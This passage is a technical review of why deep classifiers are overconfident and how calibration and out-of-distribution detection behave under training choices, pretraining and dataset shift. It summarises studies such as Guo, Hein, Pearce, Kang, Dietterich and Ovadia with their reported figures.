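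Guo and colleagues don't claim to have shown causes, but their results for size and weight decay fit the gradient argument. A larger network can fit its whole training set more easily, and after that it can lower the loss only by becoming more confident. Weight decay penalises the larger weights that this requires. The argument doesn't explain the effect of batch normalisation as directly, and Guo and colleagues could not identify its cause.

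Theory suggests that overconfidence should be worst when labels are noisy. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies linear classifiers with at least as many input dimensions as training examples. The labels are random, so even a perfect classifier would make mistakes, but the training set is still separable because there are so many dimensions. If training goes on forever, every predicted probability tends to 0 or 1, although the true probabilities lie in between. Wu and colleagues proved that the calibration error then stays above a fixed positive value and that the expected loss on new data grows without limit. Stopping at the right moment gives probabilities that approach the true ones as the training set grows, but the proof chooses that moment using the true weights, which are unknown in practice.

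Soudry and colleagues advised against using held-out loss to decide when to stop training, because accuracy may still be improving. Wu and colleagues show that this advice can fail. In some of their noisy, high-dimensional problems, any classifier that fits every training label needs exponentially more data to reach a low error rate than one whose training stops early. Longer training did make Guo and colleagues' image network more accurate, as Soudry and colleagues describe. In such a case, it may be better to keep training and then correct the confidence with temperature scaling.

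### How confident are recent classifiers?

Image classifiers still saturate, meaning that most of their confidences are very close to 1. Ullah and Khojasteh (2026) measured this in *ADS-C* while developing a way to stop people from copying a classifier through its published probabilities. They tested three residual networks, the same family as Guo and colleagues' 110-layer network.

| Test set | Network | Median confidence | Median gap between top two logits | 10th to 90th percentile of the gap |
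|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 56 layers | above 0.99999 | 14.4 | 3.9 to 21.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 50 layers, pretrained | 0.9996 | 8.3 | 1.1 to 17.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 110 layers | 0.994 | 5.5 | 0.7 to 15.0 |

A network can be saturated without being miscalibrated. If half of its answers have a confidence above 0.99999, nearly all of those answers may well be right. Ullah and Khojasteh argue that confidence depends more on the quality of the model than on the number of classes, since the Tiny-ImageNet network is more confident than the CIFAR-100 network despite having twice as many classes. That is plausible, but the two networks also differ in design, pretraining and data.

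These measurements do not establish whether newer designs such as vision transformers are as overconfident as the networks Guo and colleagues tested. Comparisons of raw ECE can also mislead, because a model's overall confidence depends partly on how long it trained. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) recommends also comparing models after temperature scaling, which removes differences in overall confidence that can hide other trends.

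Rounding interferes with the growth at about this level. In the usual 32-bit format, 1 + e^(−m) rounds to exactly 1 once m passes about 16.6. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) show in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* that standard software then computes a gradient of zero for the right class but not for the wrong ones. This mismatch can cause sudden jumps in the loss when the network is trained with Adam, a popular method that rescales each update.

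When Barron and colleagues corrected the calculation, the gap kept growing unless they used weight decay. With Adam's default settings and strong weight decay, it levelled off at about 18, which corresponds to a confidence of roughly 0.99999998. They say such extreme gaps are uncommon in standard large-scale training, and their experiments used small networks on arithmetic tasks. But the CIFAR-10 network in the table had gaps of 21 or more on a tenth of its test images.

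### Weight decay, label smoothing and focal loss

Weight decay gives the loss a finite minimum, because beyond some point larger weights add more to the penalty than they remove from the cross-entropy. The weights at that minimum can still be large. Suppose a single weight w sets the logit gap for one training example, and the penalty is (λ/2)w². With λ = 0.01, the best gap is 3.4 and the confidence is 0.97. Making the penalty a hundred times weaker only about doubles the gap, to 7.2, but raises the confidence to 0.9993. In practice, stopping training early has a similar effect to weight decay. Wu and colleagues proved that weights from gradient descent stopped at a given time have between 0.585 and 3.415 times the norm of the weights obtained with a matching penalty, and differ from them in direction by at most 45 degrees.

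Label smoothing changes the target instead. With ten classes and a smoothing level of 0.1, the label for the right class becomes 0.91 and each of the others becomes 0.01. The gradient is still the predicted probability minus the label, so it is zero when the right class has a probability of 0.91, which corresponds to a gap of 4.5 between the right class and every other. If the gap gets wider, the gradient changes sign and training narrows it. Label smoothing therefore sets a fixed target for the gaps on training examples, whereas the limit from weight decay depends on the data and the network.

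Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability of the right class and γ is often 2. With γ = 2, an example with p = 0.9 counts for a hundredth as much as it does under plain cross-entropy. The loss keeps falling as p approaches 1, so it still has no finite minimum on separable data. However, when the gap m is large, the gradient shrinks like e^(−3m) instead of e^(−m). For two classes, the theorem of Soudry and colleagues then implies that the weights grow at a third of the usual rate.

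Focal loss also lowers confidence where labels conflict. For the input with seven A labels and three B labels, focal loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of about 0.58, although the true frequency is 0.7. Slower growth may offset overconfidence elsewhere, but the true probabilities do not generally minimize the loss under either focal loss or label smoothing. The expected benefit is also smaller if temperature scaling follows. Wang and others found in 2021 that weight decay, label smoothing and focal loss make it harder to improve calibration further after training.

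### Fixing the length of the logits

*Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2022) splits the vector of logits f into its length ‖f‖ and its direction f/‖f‖. Increasing the length without changing the direction acts like lowering the temperature, so it reduces the cross-entropy on a correctly classified example. When Wei and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, the average length grew both for CIFAR-10 images and for SVHN's house numbers, which were not in the training set. Their method, logit normalisation, removes the length from the training loss.

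During training, their method divides the logit vector f by τ‖f‖ before applying softmax. The softmax input therefore always has length 1/τ, or 25 at their usual setting for CIFAR-10, so training can lower the loss only by changing the vector's direction. At test time, they apply softmax to the original logits, whose length can vary.

They also tried adding a penalty on logit length to the ordinary loss. The table gives average logit lengths on familiar and unfamiliar images, then two measures of how well confidence separates CIFAR-10 from six other image sets. The last column is the share of unfamiliar images that pass a threshold set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

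| Training loss | Length on CIFAR-10 | Length on SVHN | AUROC | Unfamiliar images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 12.8 | 10.9 | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| With a length penalty | 1.9 | 1.7 | 73.3% | 57.6% |
| With logit normalisation | 1.5 | 0.5 | 96.9% | 15.7% |

Both alternatives made the logits much shorter, but the ranking was worse with the penalty than with ordinary training. The penalty shortened the logits by nearly the same proportion on familiar and unfamiliar images. With normalisation, the logits were three times as long on familiar images as on unfamiliar ones, although no term in the loss requires this. These results show that the difference in length matters more than the length itself, but they don't explain why normalisation produces that difference.

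Normalisation helped less on harder tasks. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, it raised the average AUROC from 75.1% to 85.7%, but the network still accepted 58.5% of unfamiliar images. For photographs of places, the share accepted barely changed, falling from 81.1% to 80.2%. Classification accuracy stayed about the same on both datasets.

The method also made the raw probabilities far too low. On CIFAR-10, ECE rose from 3.2% to 67.0%, so with accuracy near 95%, average confidence was probably about 28%. Temperature scaling reduced ECE to 0.4%, slightly better than the 0.7% that ordinary training reached with the same correction.

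*How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) instead normalises the logits after training, by subtracting their average from each one and dividing by the length of the resulting vector. This amounts to using a different temperature for each input. With only two classes, every input would get the same confidence, because the centred logits are always equal and opposite, and dividing by length removes any difference in their size. Length can therefore carry useful information, and removing it at test time does not always help.

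The failure of the length penalty suggests that label smoothing, more than the other losses, may have a similar problem. Label smoothing pulls the logit gaps on familiar inputs down to a common target but does not push the gaps on unfamiliar inputs below that target. If the gaps end up similar, confidence no longer separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Weight decay is less likely to cause this problem if it mainly rescales the whole network, since that shrinks all the gaps together and, with two classes, leaves the ranking of inputs by confidence unchanged. Focal loss slows the growth of the gaps, but it also uses only familiar examples, so it could improve or worsen the ranking.

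### The level of confidence and its variation between inputs

Logit growth explains why confidence is high overall, on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, but not why it differs between inputs. In Ullah and Khojasteh's CIFAR-100 network, a tenth of the test images had a gap below 0.7 and another tenth had a gap above 15, even though the same weights and training loss produced both. Multiplying all the logits by the same factor would widen every gap without changing which input has the widest.

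Changing the loss does not remove asymptotic overconfidence either. Suppose a ten-class ReLU network with no bias terms is trained with label smoothing until its confidence is exactly 0.91 on every training example. Doubling every value in a training example doubles its logits, so the gap between the largest logit and the others goes from 4.5 to 9 and the confidence rises to 0.999, higher than on any training example. Label smoothing controls the gaps at the training examples, but the gaps still grow as those inputs are scaled up. Ordinary unfamiliar images are not scaled-up training examples, though, and they often produce smaller feature norms than familiar images, which can narrow the gaps.

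## Are deep networks more confident or more cautious on unfamiliar real inputs?

Deep networks are usually less confident on ordinary unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, but still much more confident than they should be. Hein and colleagues measured this in their CIFAR-10 network, whose ten classes are kinds of animals and vehicles. The last column of the table gives the AUROC for using confidence to tell each set of images apart from CIFAR-10's test images.

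| Images | Average confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.95 | |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.80 | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.76 | 85.6% |
| Classrooms | 0.74 | 87.2% |
| Smoothed noise | 0.83 | 82.7% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.00 | 3.5% |

The network classifies 91% of the test images correctly, so a confidence of 0.95 is only slightly too high for them. A house number belongs to none of the ten classes, so the confidence for it should be about 0.10, an even split among them. The drop from 0.95 to 0.80 is less than a fifth of the way to 0.10. A confidence threshold that accepts 95% of the test images would also accept 78% of the house numbers.

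Confidence doesn't track unfamiliarity very closely. To a person, a photograph of a classroom would probably look more like a photograph of an animal than noise does, but the network is more confident on noise. When Hein and colleagues trained a network to give low confidence on noise, its confidence fell to 0.10 on noise and 0.33 on house numbers, but barely changed on classrooms or CIFAR-100 photographs.

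### Why confidence falls at all

The proof about scaled-up inputs doesn't explain why confidence falls on some unfamiliar images. Pearce and colleagues looked for an explanation. In the earlier studies they collected, softmax confidence separated familiar from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of 75% to 99%, and methods designed for this task typically added only 1 to 5 points. They attribute this partial success to two by-products of ordinary training: evenly spaced class directions, and features that respond weakly to unfamiliar inputs.

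The directions are those of the last layer's weight vectors, one for each class. To compute a logit, the layer multiplies the length of the class's weight vector, the length of the feature vector and the cosine of the angle between them. Pearce and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, a form of cross-entropy with a penalty on large weights is lowest when the class vectors have equal lengths and point as far apart as possible. The angle between any two vectors is then 120 degrees for three classes and about 96 degrees for ten. Trained networks came fairly close to this arrangement, although the vectors for related classes, such as dog breeds, were closer together.

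Spacing the class vectors evenly enlarges the region where no class clearly leads, so an unfamiliar input is more likely to land there. To test this, Pearce and colleagues fixed the class vectors of a small network in various arrangements and trained the rest of it to recognise three digits. Accuracy was about 99.5% every time, but the network separated clothing from digits well only when the vectors were evenly spaced or were trained with the rest of the network.

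The weak response to unfamiliar inputs comes from the layers before the last one. Training tunes these layers to patterns that distinguish the known classes, and an unfamiliar image is unlikely to contain those patterns, at least in the usual combinations. Pearce and colleagues ran more than 100 million random 9-by-9-pixel black-and-white images through a digit classifier. The images classified with the highest confidence were noisy, but all had digit-like features.

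Pearce and colleagues combine the two effects in a simplified formula for a network with K classes:

confidence = 1 / (1 + (K − 1) × e^(−s(c + 1/(K − 1)))).

Here s is the feature norm, the length of the last hidden layer's output, which measures how strongly the network responds. The cosine c measures how closely the features point towards the nearest class, and so how familiar their combination is. The formula assumes that the class vectors are perfectly spaced and of length 1, and that the features make the same angle with every class except the nearest. For ten classes it gives:

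| Feature norm s | Cosine c | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.9 | 0.997 |
| 8 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.51 |

An input can therefore lose half its strength or half its familiarity and still receive a confidence near 0.9, so an average confidence of 0.80 on house numbers is less surprising.

### Extrapolation and feature overlap

Softmax confidence can fail on an unfamiliar image in two main ways. In what Pearce and colleagues call extrapolation, the image's features land beyond those of the training images, where softmax is even more confident. In feature overlap, the image's features land among those of the training images, so no score computed from the last hidden layer can distinguish it from a familiar image.

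To estimate how much each matters, Pearce and colleagues fitted bell-shaped clusters to the training features and scored each image by how densely training features surround it. This score can detect extrapolation, because density is low beyond the clusters, but it can't detect overlap. They trained an 18-layer residual network on each of five datasets and used the other four as unfamiliar images. Softmax entropy gave an average AUROC of 88.4%, and density gave 92.6%. They attribute the 4.2-point difference to extrapolation and the 7.4 points between density and a perfect score to overlap, contrary to the common view that extrapolation is the main problem.

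Both figures are rough. The 4.2 points include familiar images that are ambiguous, for which low confidence is appropriate. The 7.4 points include any errors in the density estimate, so the true overlap may be smaller. The results also differ clearly between datasets, which the averages don't show.

| Training set | Lost to extrapolation | Lost to overlap |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 3.2 | 0.5 |
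| Fashion MNIST clothing | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.0 | 17.5 |

Extrapolation accounts for most of the loss on the two simple greyscale datasets, while overlap accounts for most of it on the three colour photograph datasets.

Pearce and colleagues then took a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further (fine-tuned it) on each of five other datasets: satellite images, cancer images, pets, flowers and beans. With the other four sets as unfamiliar images, confidence reached an average AUROC of 99.0% and density almost 100%. They conclude that pretraining gives a network more varied features, which reduces overlap. They may well be right, but this comparison can't isolate the effect of pretraining, because the architecture also changed and pets are much easier to tell from satellite images than CIFAR-10 is from CIFAR-100.

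### Reversion to a constant prediction

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) argue in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that as inputs become less familiar, a network's outputs tend to move towards one fixed prediction. This prediction, called the optimal constant solution, is the output that would give the lowest training loss if the network had to ignore its input.

The constant depends on the loss. For cross-entropy, it is the frequency of each class in the training set, so ten equally common classes each get a probability of 0.1. For squared error, it is the average training label. For networks that predict a bell curve, it is the curve with the mean and spread of the training labels.

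In Kang and colleagues' tests, the bell-curve networks predicted a wider spread on unfamiliar inputs, as the hypothesis requires. This is evidence against another explanation, that unfamiliar inputs merely make all of a network's outputs smaller. Smaller outputs would also lower a classifier's confidence, because its logits would shrink, but they would make the predicted spread narrower.

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets, using cross-entropy, squared error or the bell-curve loss. The networks included convolutional networks for images and DistilBERT, a small transformer, for text. The unfamiliar inputs included corrupted photographs, sketches of known objects, skin images from other countries, blurred faces and product reviews by new customers. To measure unfamiliarity, they trained a simple classifier to tell each test set from the training data. Its score is 0.5 if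 the two look the same and 1 if it can separate them perfectly. The networks' predictions were generally closer to the constant when this score was higher.

The review test is weaker evidence than the others because it included only new reviews that the network had misclassified. Networks tend to be less confident on their mistakes, so this selection alone would move the average prediction towards the constant. Most of the tests also used altered examples of known classes, such as a sketch of a dog, rather than objects from unknown classes. A network can also move towards the constant without getting near it, as Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network did on house numbers.

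### Why features shrink

Kang and colleagues trace the pattern to the network's layers. Each layer multiplies its input features by a matrix of weights and adds constants called biases. Features from training images lie mostly along a few directions, largely the ones that the weights amplify, while features from unfamiliar images lie partly along others.

Suppose a layer doubles the first of two features and multiplies the second by 0.1. A training image with features (3, 1) produces (6, 0.1), while an unfamiliar image with features (1, 3) produces (2, 0.3). The two inputs are equally long, but the unfamiliar image's output is only about a third as long as the training image's. If later layers shrink it further, the unfamiliar image has little effect on the final output, and the biases largely determine the prediction.

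In the networks Kang and colleagues examined, features from unfamiliar images shrank in the later layers, and shrank more as the images became less familiar. When they set the features at a late layer to zero and kept only the biases, the output was close to the optimal constant solution. They found similar shrinkage in a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet and in smaller networks with batch or layer normalisation.

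They also prove a theorem about simplified ReLU networks, with two classes and no biases, trained in infinitely small steps with an exponential loss on inputs of length at most 1. If such a network is deep and wide enough, each layer ends up passing on little more than one direction. If the features of unfamiliar inputs in some layer have an average length of at most ε along that direction, the size of the final output is at most about a constant times the sum of ε and a second term that depends on depth.

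The theorem makes shrinkage plausible but doesn't guarantee it, because the second term stays above zero even when ε is zero. Kang and colleagues also expect that unfamiliar features won't align with the special direction, since nothing in training makes them do so, but they don't prove this. In a separate result for networks with a bias in the last layer, that bias depends only on the labels of the training examples closest to the boundary, so it matches the optimal constant only if those examples have about the same mix of classes as the whole training set.

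*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) makes a similar theoretical argument about tabular foundation models, which are networks pretrained to make predictions from new tables of data. For a familiar input, the model's features are an average that gives more weight to similar examples, so they depend strongly on the input. Farther from the data, the weights depend less on the input, and in the limit where the new data no longer overlap with the old, every input gets the same features. The model's predictions would then be alike, but they would be cautious only if the shared features happened to produce a cautious prediction.

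### When features grow instead

The theorem of Hein and colleagues and the findings of Kang and colleagues are compatible because they concern different changes to the features. Scaling up an input to a ReLU network without biases enlarges its features by the same factor but doesn't change their direction, so in the simplified formula s grows while c stays fixed. An unfamiliar image with s = 4 and c = 0.45 has a confidence of 0.51. Doubling its pixel values raises the confidence to 0.91, and quadrupling them raises it to 0.999. Kang and colleagues' theorem excludes this growth by limiting the length of the inputs.

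Researchers often illustrate overconfidence with plots of networks with only two inputs. Pearce and colleagues argue that these plots misrepresent deep networks. With two inputs, the layers have little to filter out, and the most obvious way to create an outlier is to scale up a training example. Their argument works well for images but is less reassuring for a network that takes a few measurements with no fixed maximum.

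Features can also grow without scaling the input. Kang and colleagues slightly changed the pixels of handwritten digits to increase a classifier's loss. The altered digits produced larger features than real ones did, and the predictions moved away from the optimal constant. They suggest that searching for changes that increase the loss finds inputs whose features line up closely with the network's weights.

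Kang and colleagues' other exception arose without any search, in a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. When the photographs were blurred, its predictions moved towards the constant. With impulse noise, which scatters extreme pixel values over the image, its features grew, its predictions moved away from the constant and its age estimates rose. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, ordinary damage to an image can strengthen a network's response by resembling a pattern it has learned to detect.

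### The familiarity hypothesis

To explain such failures in general, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) argue in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that scores based on a classifier's logits work mainly by detecting that familiar features are missing, and hardly at all by detecting that something new is present.

They trained a network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and counted the features whose activation was above 1. Images from the six known classes averaged about ten such features, and images from the other four classes averaged about six. In another experiment, they blurred only the main object in each photograph to find which features depended on it. In the unfamiliar photograph with the lowest top logit, weaker responses from features that normally signal the object had lowered that logit by 6.2, while the other three types of feature they tracked had lowered it by only 1.3 in total.

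The hypothesis predicts that hiding a familiar object will make it look new. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the familiar objects, the AUROC for telling them from unfamiliar ones fell from 67% to 54%, close to chance. The hypothesis also predicts that more specific features will make unfamiliar objects easier to detect. They trained a network on ten classes from CIFAR-100 and measured how well the top logit separated these from ten unknown classes. Adding 80 other classes to the training set raised the AUROC from 76% to 89%, although the score still used only the logits of the original ten.

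Dietterich and Guyer expect the method to fail when a photograph contains both a familiar and a new object. A dog beside an unknown machine still activates the features for "dog", so the top logit stays high and the method misses the machine. Dividing the photograph into objects and scoring each separately could help.

A single new object can cause the same problem if it looks enough like a known one. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for a network's tendency to mistake new categories for similar known ones with high confidence. Dietterich and Guyer's ImageNet results fit this description. The AUROC of softmax confidence was 79% on an easier set of 1,000 new classes and 72% on a harder one.

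*Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) argues that detectors relying only on familiar features will consistently miss anomalies made of features that the pretrained network doesn't capture. For example, if a network has learned to recognise a machine part by its outline and has no feature for rust, a rusty part may produce almost the same features as a clean one. This is another cause of feature overlap, and a better score computed from the same features can't fix it.

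### Newer training methods and pretrained models

Recent tests support the idea that confidence mostly measures whether a network recognises one of its classes. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 56 versions of ResNet-50, all ImageNet classifiers but trained in different ways. Softmax confidence separated unfamiliar images from correctly classified familiar ones with an average AUROC of 90.7%. It separated them from misclassified familiar images with an average of only 67.7%, so the networks' confidence was much more similar on these two groups.

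The networks contained information that their confidence did not reflect. GRAM, a method that uses statistics of the features from many layers, scored 89.7% on both correctly classified and misclassified images. It did no better than chance at telling these two groups apart, so it seems to measure how unfamiliar an image is separately from how difficult it is.

More accurate networks were not always better at detecting unfamiliar images. Krumpl and colleagues averaged the results of 21 detection methods and found that detection performance (AUROC) rose with accuracy up to 76%, the accuracy of the standard ResNet-50, then declined slightly (a rank correlation of −0.08). Some training methods had clear effects. Strong regularisation, such as training on blends of two images, narrowed the range of the top logits and increased the overlap between familiar and unfamiliar images.

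Pretrained models also raise a problem for the shrinking-feature account. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) studied 44 ImageNet classifiers, many of them pretrained on larger datasets, and reported that unfamiliar images do not generally have smaller feature norms. In some widely used pretrained models, unfamiliar images can have larger norms than familiar ones. They say that earlier reports of smaller norms came mostly from simple networks trained for an unusually long time. However, images of a single colour often have small norms, probably because they contain little variation for the network to respond to.

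These findings limit how widely Kang and colleagues' mechanism applies, but they don't imply that confidence rises on unfamiliar images. In the simplified formula, confidence can still fall if the features point less closely towards any class. Müller and Hein's main result suggests that the direction of the features is often a more useful signal than their length. They studied the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features are from the nearest class average, allowing for how much features normally vary. In many models, images with short feature vectors had small distances, so the method treated even unfamiliar ones as familiar. Dividing each feature vector by its length, which leaves only its direction, improved detection of unfamiliar images in 41 of the 44 models.

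That result also qualifies Dietterich and Guyer's prediction that the top logit would beat the Mahalanobis distance. It did in their own small networks, by 88% to 60% on CIFAR-10, but the distance with normalised features was the most effective method overall on Müller and Hein's larger models.

Pretraining seems to help most when fine-tuning preserves the original features. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that the features of DINOv2, a large image model pretrained without labels, work well for detecting unfamiliar images. CLIP, which was trained on captioned images, was much less effective when the classes were very similar. Simply fine-tuning such models on the familiar classes made detection worse, which the paper attributes to a loss of general features. Pearce and colleagues' pretrained network scored almost perfectly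 after fine-tuning, but it had to distinguish subjects as different as flowers and satellite images, a task that may need few of the features that fine-tuning removes.

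## What happens to calibration when the data shift?

When inputs are altered, for example by blurring photographs, a network's accuracy usually falls faster than its confidence. Ideally, both would fall by the same amount. Suppose a network has an average confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.88 on ordinary test images, and that blurring the images lowers its confidence to 0.80 and its accuracy to 0.55. The network is much more overconfident even though its confidence has fallen, because the gap between confidence and accuracy has grown from 0.02 to 0.25.

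A similar jump in ECE can occur in real measurements. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports that a digit classifier trained on house numbers and postal digits had an ECE of 0.015 on those two sources and 0.162 on the handwritten digits of MNIST.

One likely reason is that damage to an image can remove the information a network needs without changing its features much. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into features, on satellite and aerial pictures. They trained a simple classifier on top of each encoder, then added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images. At the third of five levels of cloud, average accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.34.

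Half of these encoders had learned from satellite or aerial images, and their features changed little under corruption. On a similarity scale where 1 means the arrangement of features is unchanged, they scored about 0.82, against 0.61 for encoders pretrained on everyday photographs. The classifier on top receives nearly the same features, so it stays confident. With the satellite encoders, 14% of test images had features that moved more than usual and were classified confidently but wrongly, compared with 6% for the others. The link between rigid features and overconfidence is a correlation across a small number of encoders, and one of them, Panopticon, had rigid features but was the least overconfident.

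### The 2019 benchmark

Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison of methods for keeping a network calibrated under shift. They altered the test photographs of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in 16 ways, such as blurring and pixelation, at five strengths each, producing 80 versions of each test set. They also used text and records of online advertisements, and replaced a growing share of the entries in the advertising records with random ones.

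They compared an untreated network with temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles of ten separately trained networks, and variational inference, which learns a probability distribution for every weight. They also applied dropout and variational inference to only the last layer. The table gives the median ECE over the altered test sets, followed by the upper quartile, which a quarter of those sets exceed.

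| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.127, 0.288 | 0.102, 0.164 | 0.097, 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049, 0.180 | 0.072, 0.129 | 0.113, 0.149 |
| Ensemble | 0.037, 0.110 | 0.032, 0.053 | 0.100, 0.141 |
| Dropout | 0.034, 0.174 | 0.043, 0.109 | 0.085, 0.116 |
| Variational inference | 0.064, 0.187 | not run | 0.254, 0.254 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.136, 0.292 | 0.071, 0.123 | 0.100, 0.136 |
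| Last-layer variational inference | 0.135, 0.275 | 0.106, 0.148 | 0.127, 0.162 |

Ovadia and colleagues concluded that better calibration on ordinary test data does not usually carry over to shifted data. Temperature scaling is the clearest example. On CIFAR-10, it cut ECE by 61% (from 0.057 to 0.022) at the lower quartile, where calibration held up best, but by only 38% at the upper quartile. On ImageNet, the reduction was 46% at the lower quartile and 21% at the upper. Temperature scaling couldn't keep ECE low, although it was always better than no treatment on these photographs, and the absolute reduction was larger at the upper quartile on both datasets.

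On the advertising data, temperature scaling made calibration worse. A fitted temperature below 1 would explain this. If the network was slightly underconfident on ordinary held-out data, temperature scaling would have raised its confidence, which would worsen any overconfidence caused by the shift.

Ensembles did best on the photographs, especially under strong corruption. Doubling the number of filters in a single network brought no improvement at medium and high levels of corruption, so the extra size of an ensemble does not explain its advantage. Most of the benefit came from the first five networks. On the advertising data, ensembles had the best Brier score at most levels of shift, but dropout had the lowest ECE, and the ensembles' ECE was slightly higher than the untreated network's.

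The results for last-layer methods are less clear than the paper's text suggests. Ovadia and colleagues write that both methods did worse than the untreated network on shifted images. That is true of the CIFAR-10 medians, but on ImageNet last-layer dropout clearly beat the untreated network and did about as well as temperature scaling. Last-layer variational inference stayed close to the untreated network on both datasets. In the text experiment, a classifier trained on ten newsgroup topics received posts on ten other topics and sentences from an unrelated collection. Both last-layer methods gave more confident wrong answers on these inputs than the untreated network did.

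Results on small datasets were misleading. On strongly rotated or displaced MNIST digits, full variational inference beat every other method by a wide margin, despite having the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits. But it did very poorly on the advertising data and was hard to get working on ImageNet. Even the best method, the ensemble, could leave serious errors. On a mixture of DNA sequences from known and unknown bacteria, fewer than 65% of its answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 were right.

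### Do newer networks keep their calibration?

The networks in the 2019 benchmark were convolutional or older designs. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* tested 180 image classifiers from 16 families on ImageNet and shifted versions of it. Calibration still worsened as corruption increased, but more slowly in vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, another design without convolutions. For some of these families, ECE rose so slowly that the loss of accuracy is probably the bigger practical problem.

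Within most families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated on ordinary images but better calibrated on heavily corrupted ones. The amount of pretraining data made little difference on ordinary images. For one 50-layer network, ECE after temperature scaling was 0.0185 with either 1.3 million or 300 million pretraining images. These results point to architecture as a major cause of the differences between families, though the study did not isolate which part matters.

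The same study found that the models with the best calibration on ordinary images tended to have the best calibration on shifted ones. This seems to contradict Ovadia and colleagues, but they compared different treatments of the same architecture, whereas the later study compared architectures. The pattern did not hold in the satellite tests of Lehmann and colleagues, where the encoders' ECE rankings on clean images and under the third level of cloud had a correlation of only 0.07. The encoders' ECEs on clean images may have been too similar (around 0.04) for their order to mean much.

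These comparisons also depend on how researchers compute ECE. When each confidence group contains few examples, chance differences between accuracy and confidence inflate ECE by an amount that depends on the model's accuracy. For one family of networks in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, changing the number of groups reversed whether more accurate models appeared better or worse calibrated.

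Vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, have since improved calibration on shifted versions of ImageNet. *M-PFT* (2026) tested one such model on four of these: newly collected photographs, sketches, artistic renditions, and photographs that people selected because an older network misclassified them. Without training on ImageNet's labelled examples, the model had an average ECE of 0.039, and the paper's tuning method reduced this to 0.020.

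For comparison, *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift* (Zou, Deng and Zheng, 2023) tested an uncorrected 152-layer residual network on versions of the same four kinds. Its average ECE was 0.257, or 0.173 without the photographs selected for difficulty. The two tests differ in other ways, including the classes they cover, but the gap is large. Part of the gap may arise because more varied training sets already include many sketches and paintings, so these images are less of a shift for models trained on them.

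### Eight tasks with real shifts

Blurring photographs in software is a convenient way to simulate the changes that occur in use, but the results may not hold for real changes. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts. Four tasks were medical: mammograms from other scanners, chest X-rays from another hospital, retinal photographs from other countries, and tissue samples with different staining. The others included images from wildlife cameras in new places, drawings of objects that the networks had been trained to recognize in photographs, and new varieties of familiar classes.

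The study combined five training losses with ten methods of correcting confidence after training. It also compared networks trained from scratch with networks fine-tuned from foundation models such as DINOv2 and CLIP. The fine-tuned networks were substantially better calibrated under shift, regardless of the correction method. A comparison between two transformers of the same size, one trained from scratch and one pretrained, suggested that pretraining was responsible. This is compatible with the earlier finding about the amount of pretraining data, because that comparison included only pretrained networks.

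Among the corrections for single networks, the most effective step was to add a few irrelevant images to the calibration set. Roschewitz and colleagues used photographs of textures, about a tenth as many as the ordinary calibration images, and labelled each with equal probabilities for every class. They then fitted the temperature as usual. Adding the textures improved calibration under shift across all eight tasks, which included classifying mammograms and wildlife. Plain temperature scaling with textures did at least as well as a more complicated method designed for shifted data. When every method used the textures, the methods did not differ significantly.

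In a simplified example with invented numbers, a two-class network gives every input the same logit gap and classifies 900 of the 1,000 inputs in its calibration set correctly. Cross-entropy is then lowest at a temperature that makes every confidence 0.90. Adding 100 textures to the set, each labelled half one class and half the other, lowers the best confidence to (900 + 50) / 1,100, or 0.864. This reduces overconfidence from 0.20 to 0.164 in a new setting where accuracy is 0.70, but makes the network underconfident by 0.036 on ordinary inputs.

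Roschewitz and colleagues found this trade-off on five of the eight tasks, and calibration error on ordinary inputs sometimes rose substantially. A single temperature applies equally to shifted and ordinary inputs, so raising it makes the network more cautious about both. The researchers also tested a method that adjusts the temperature for each input based on how far its features are from those of known examples. This method helped considerably on mammograms, made little difference on several other tasks and, with some corrections, made calibration worse on tissue samples.

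When no correction followed training, combining label smoothing with entropy regularisation, which rewards a network for spreading out its probabilities, gave the best calibration under shift. For networks trained from scratch, this combination had the lowest ECE on seven of the eight tasks, and on two of them its ECE was half that of ordinary cross-entropy. Neither technique was as consistent alone. After correction, no loss consistently beat cross-entropy.

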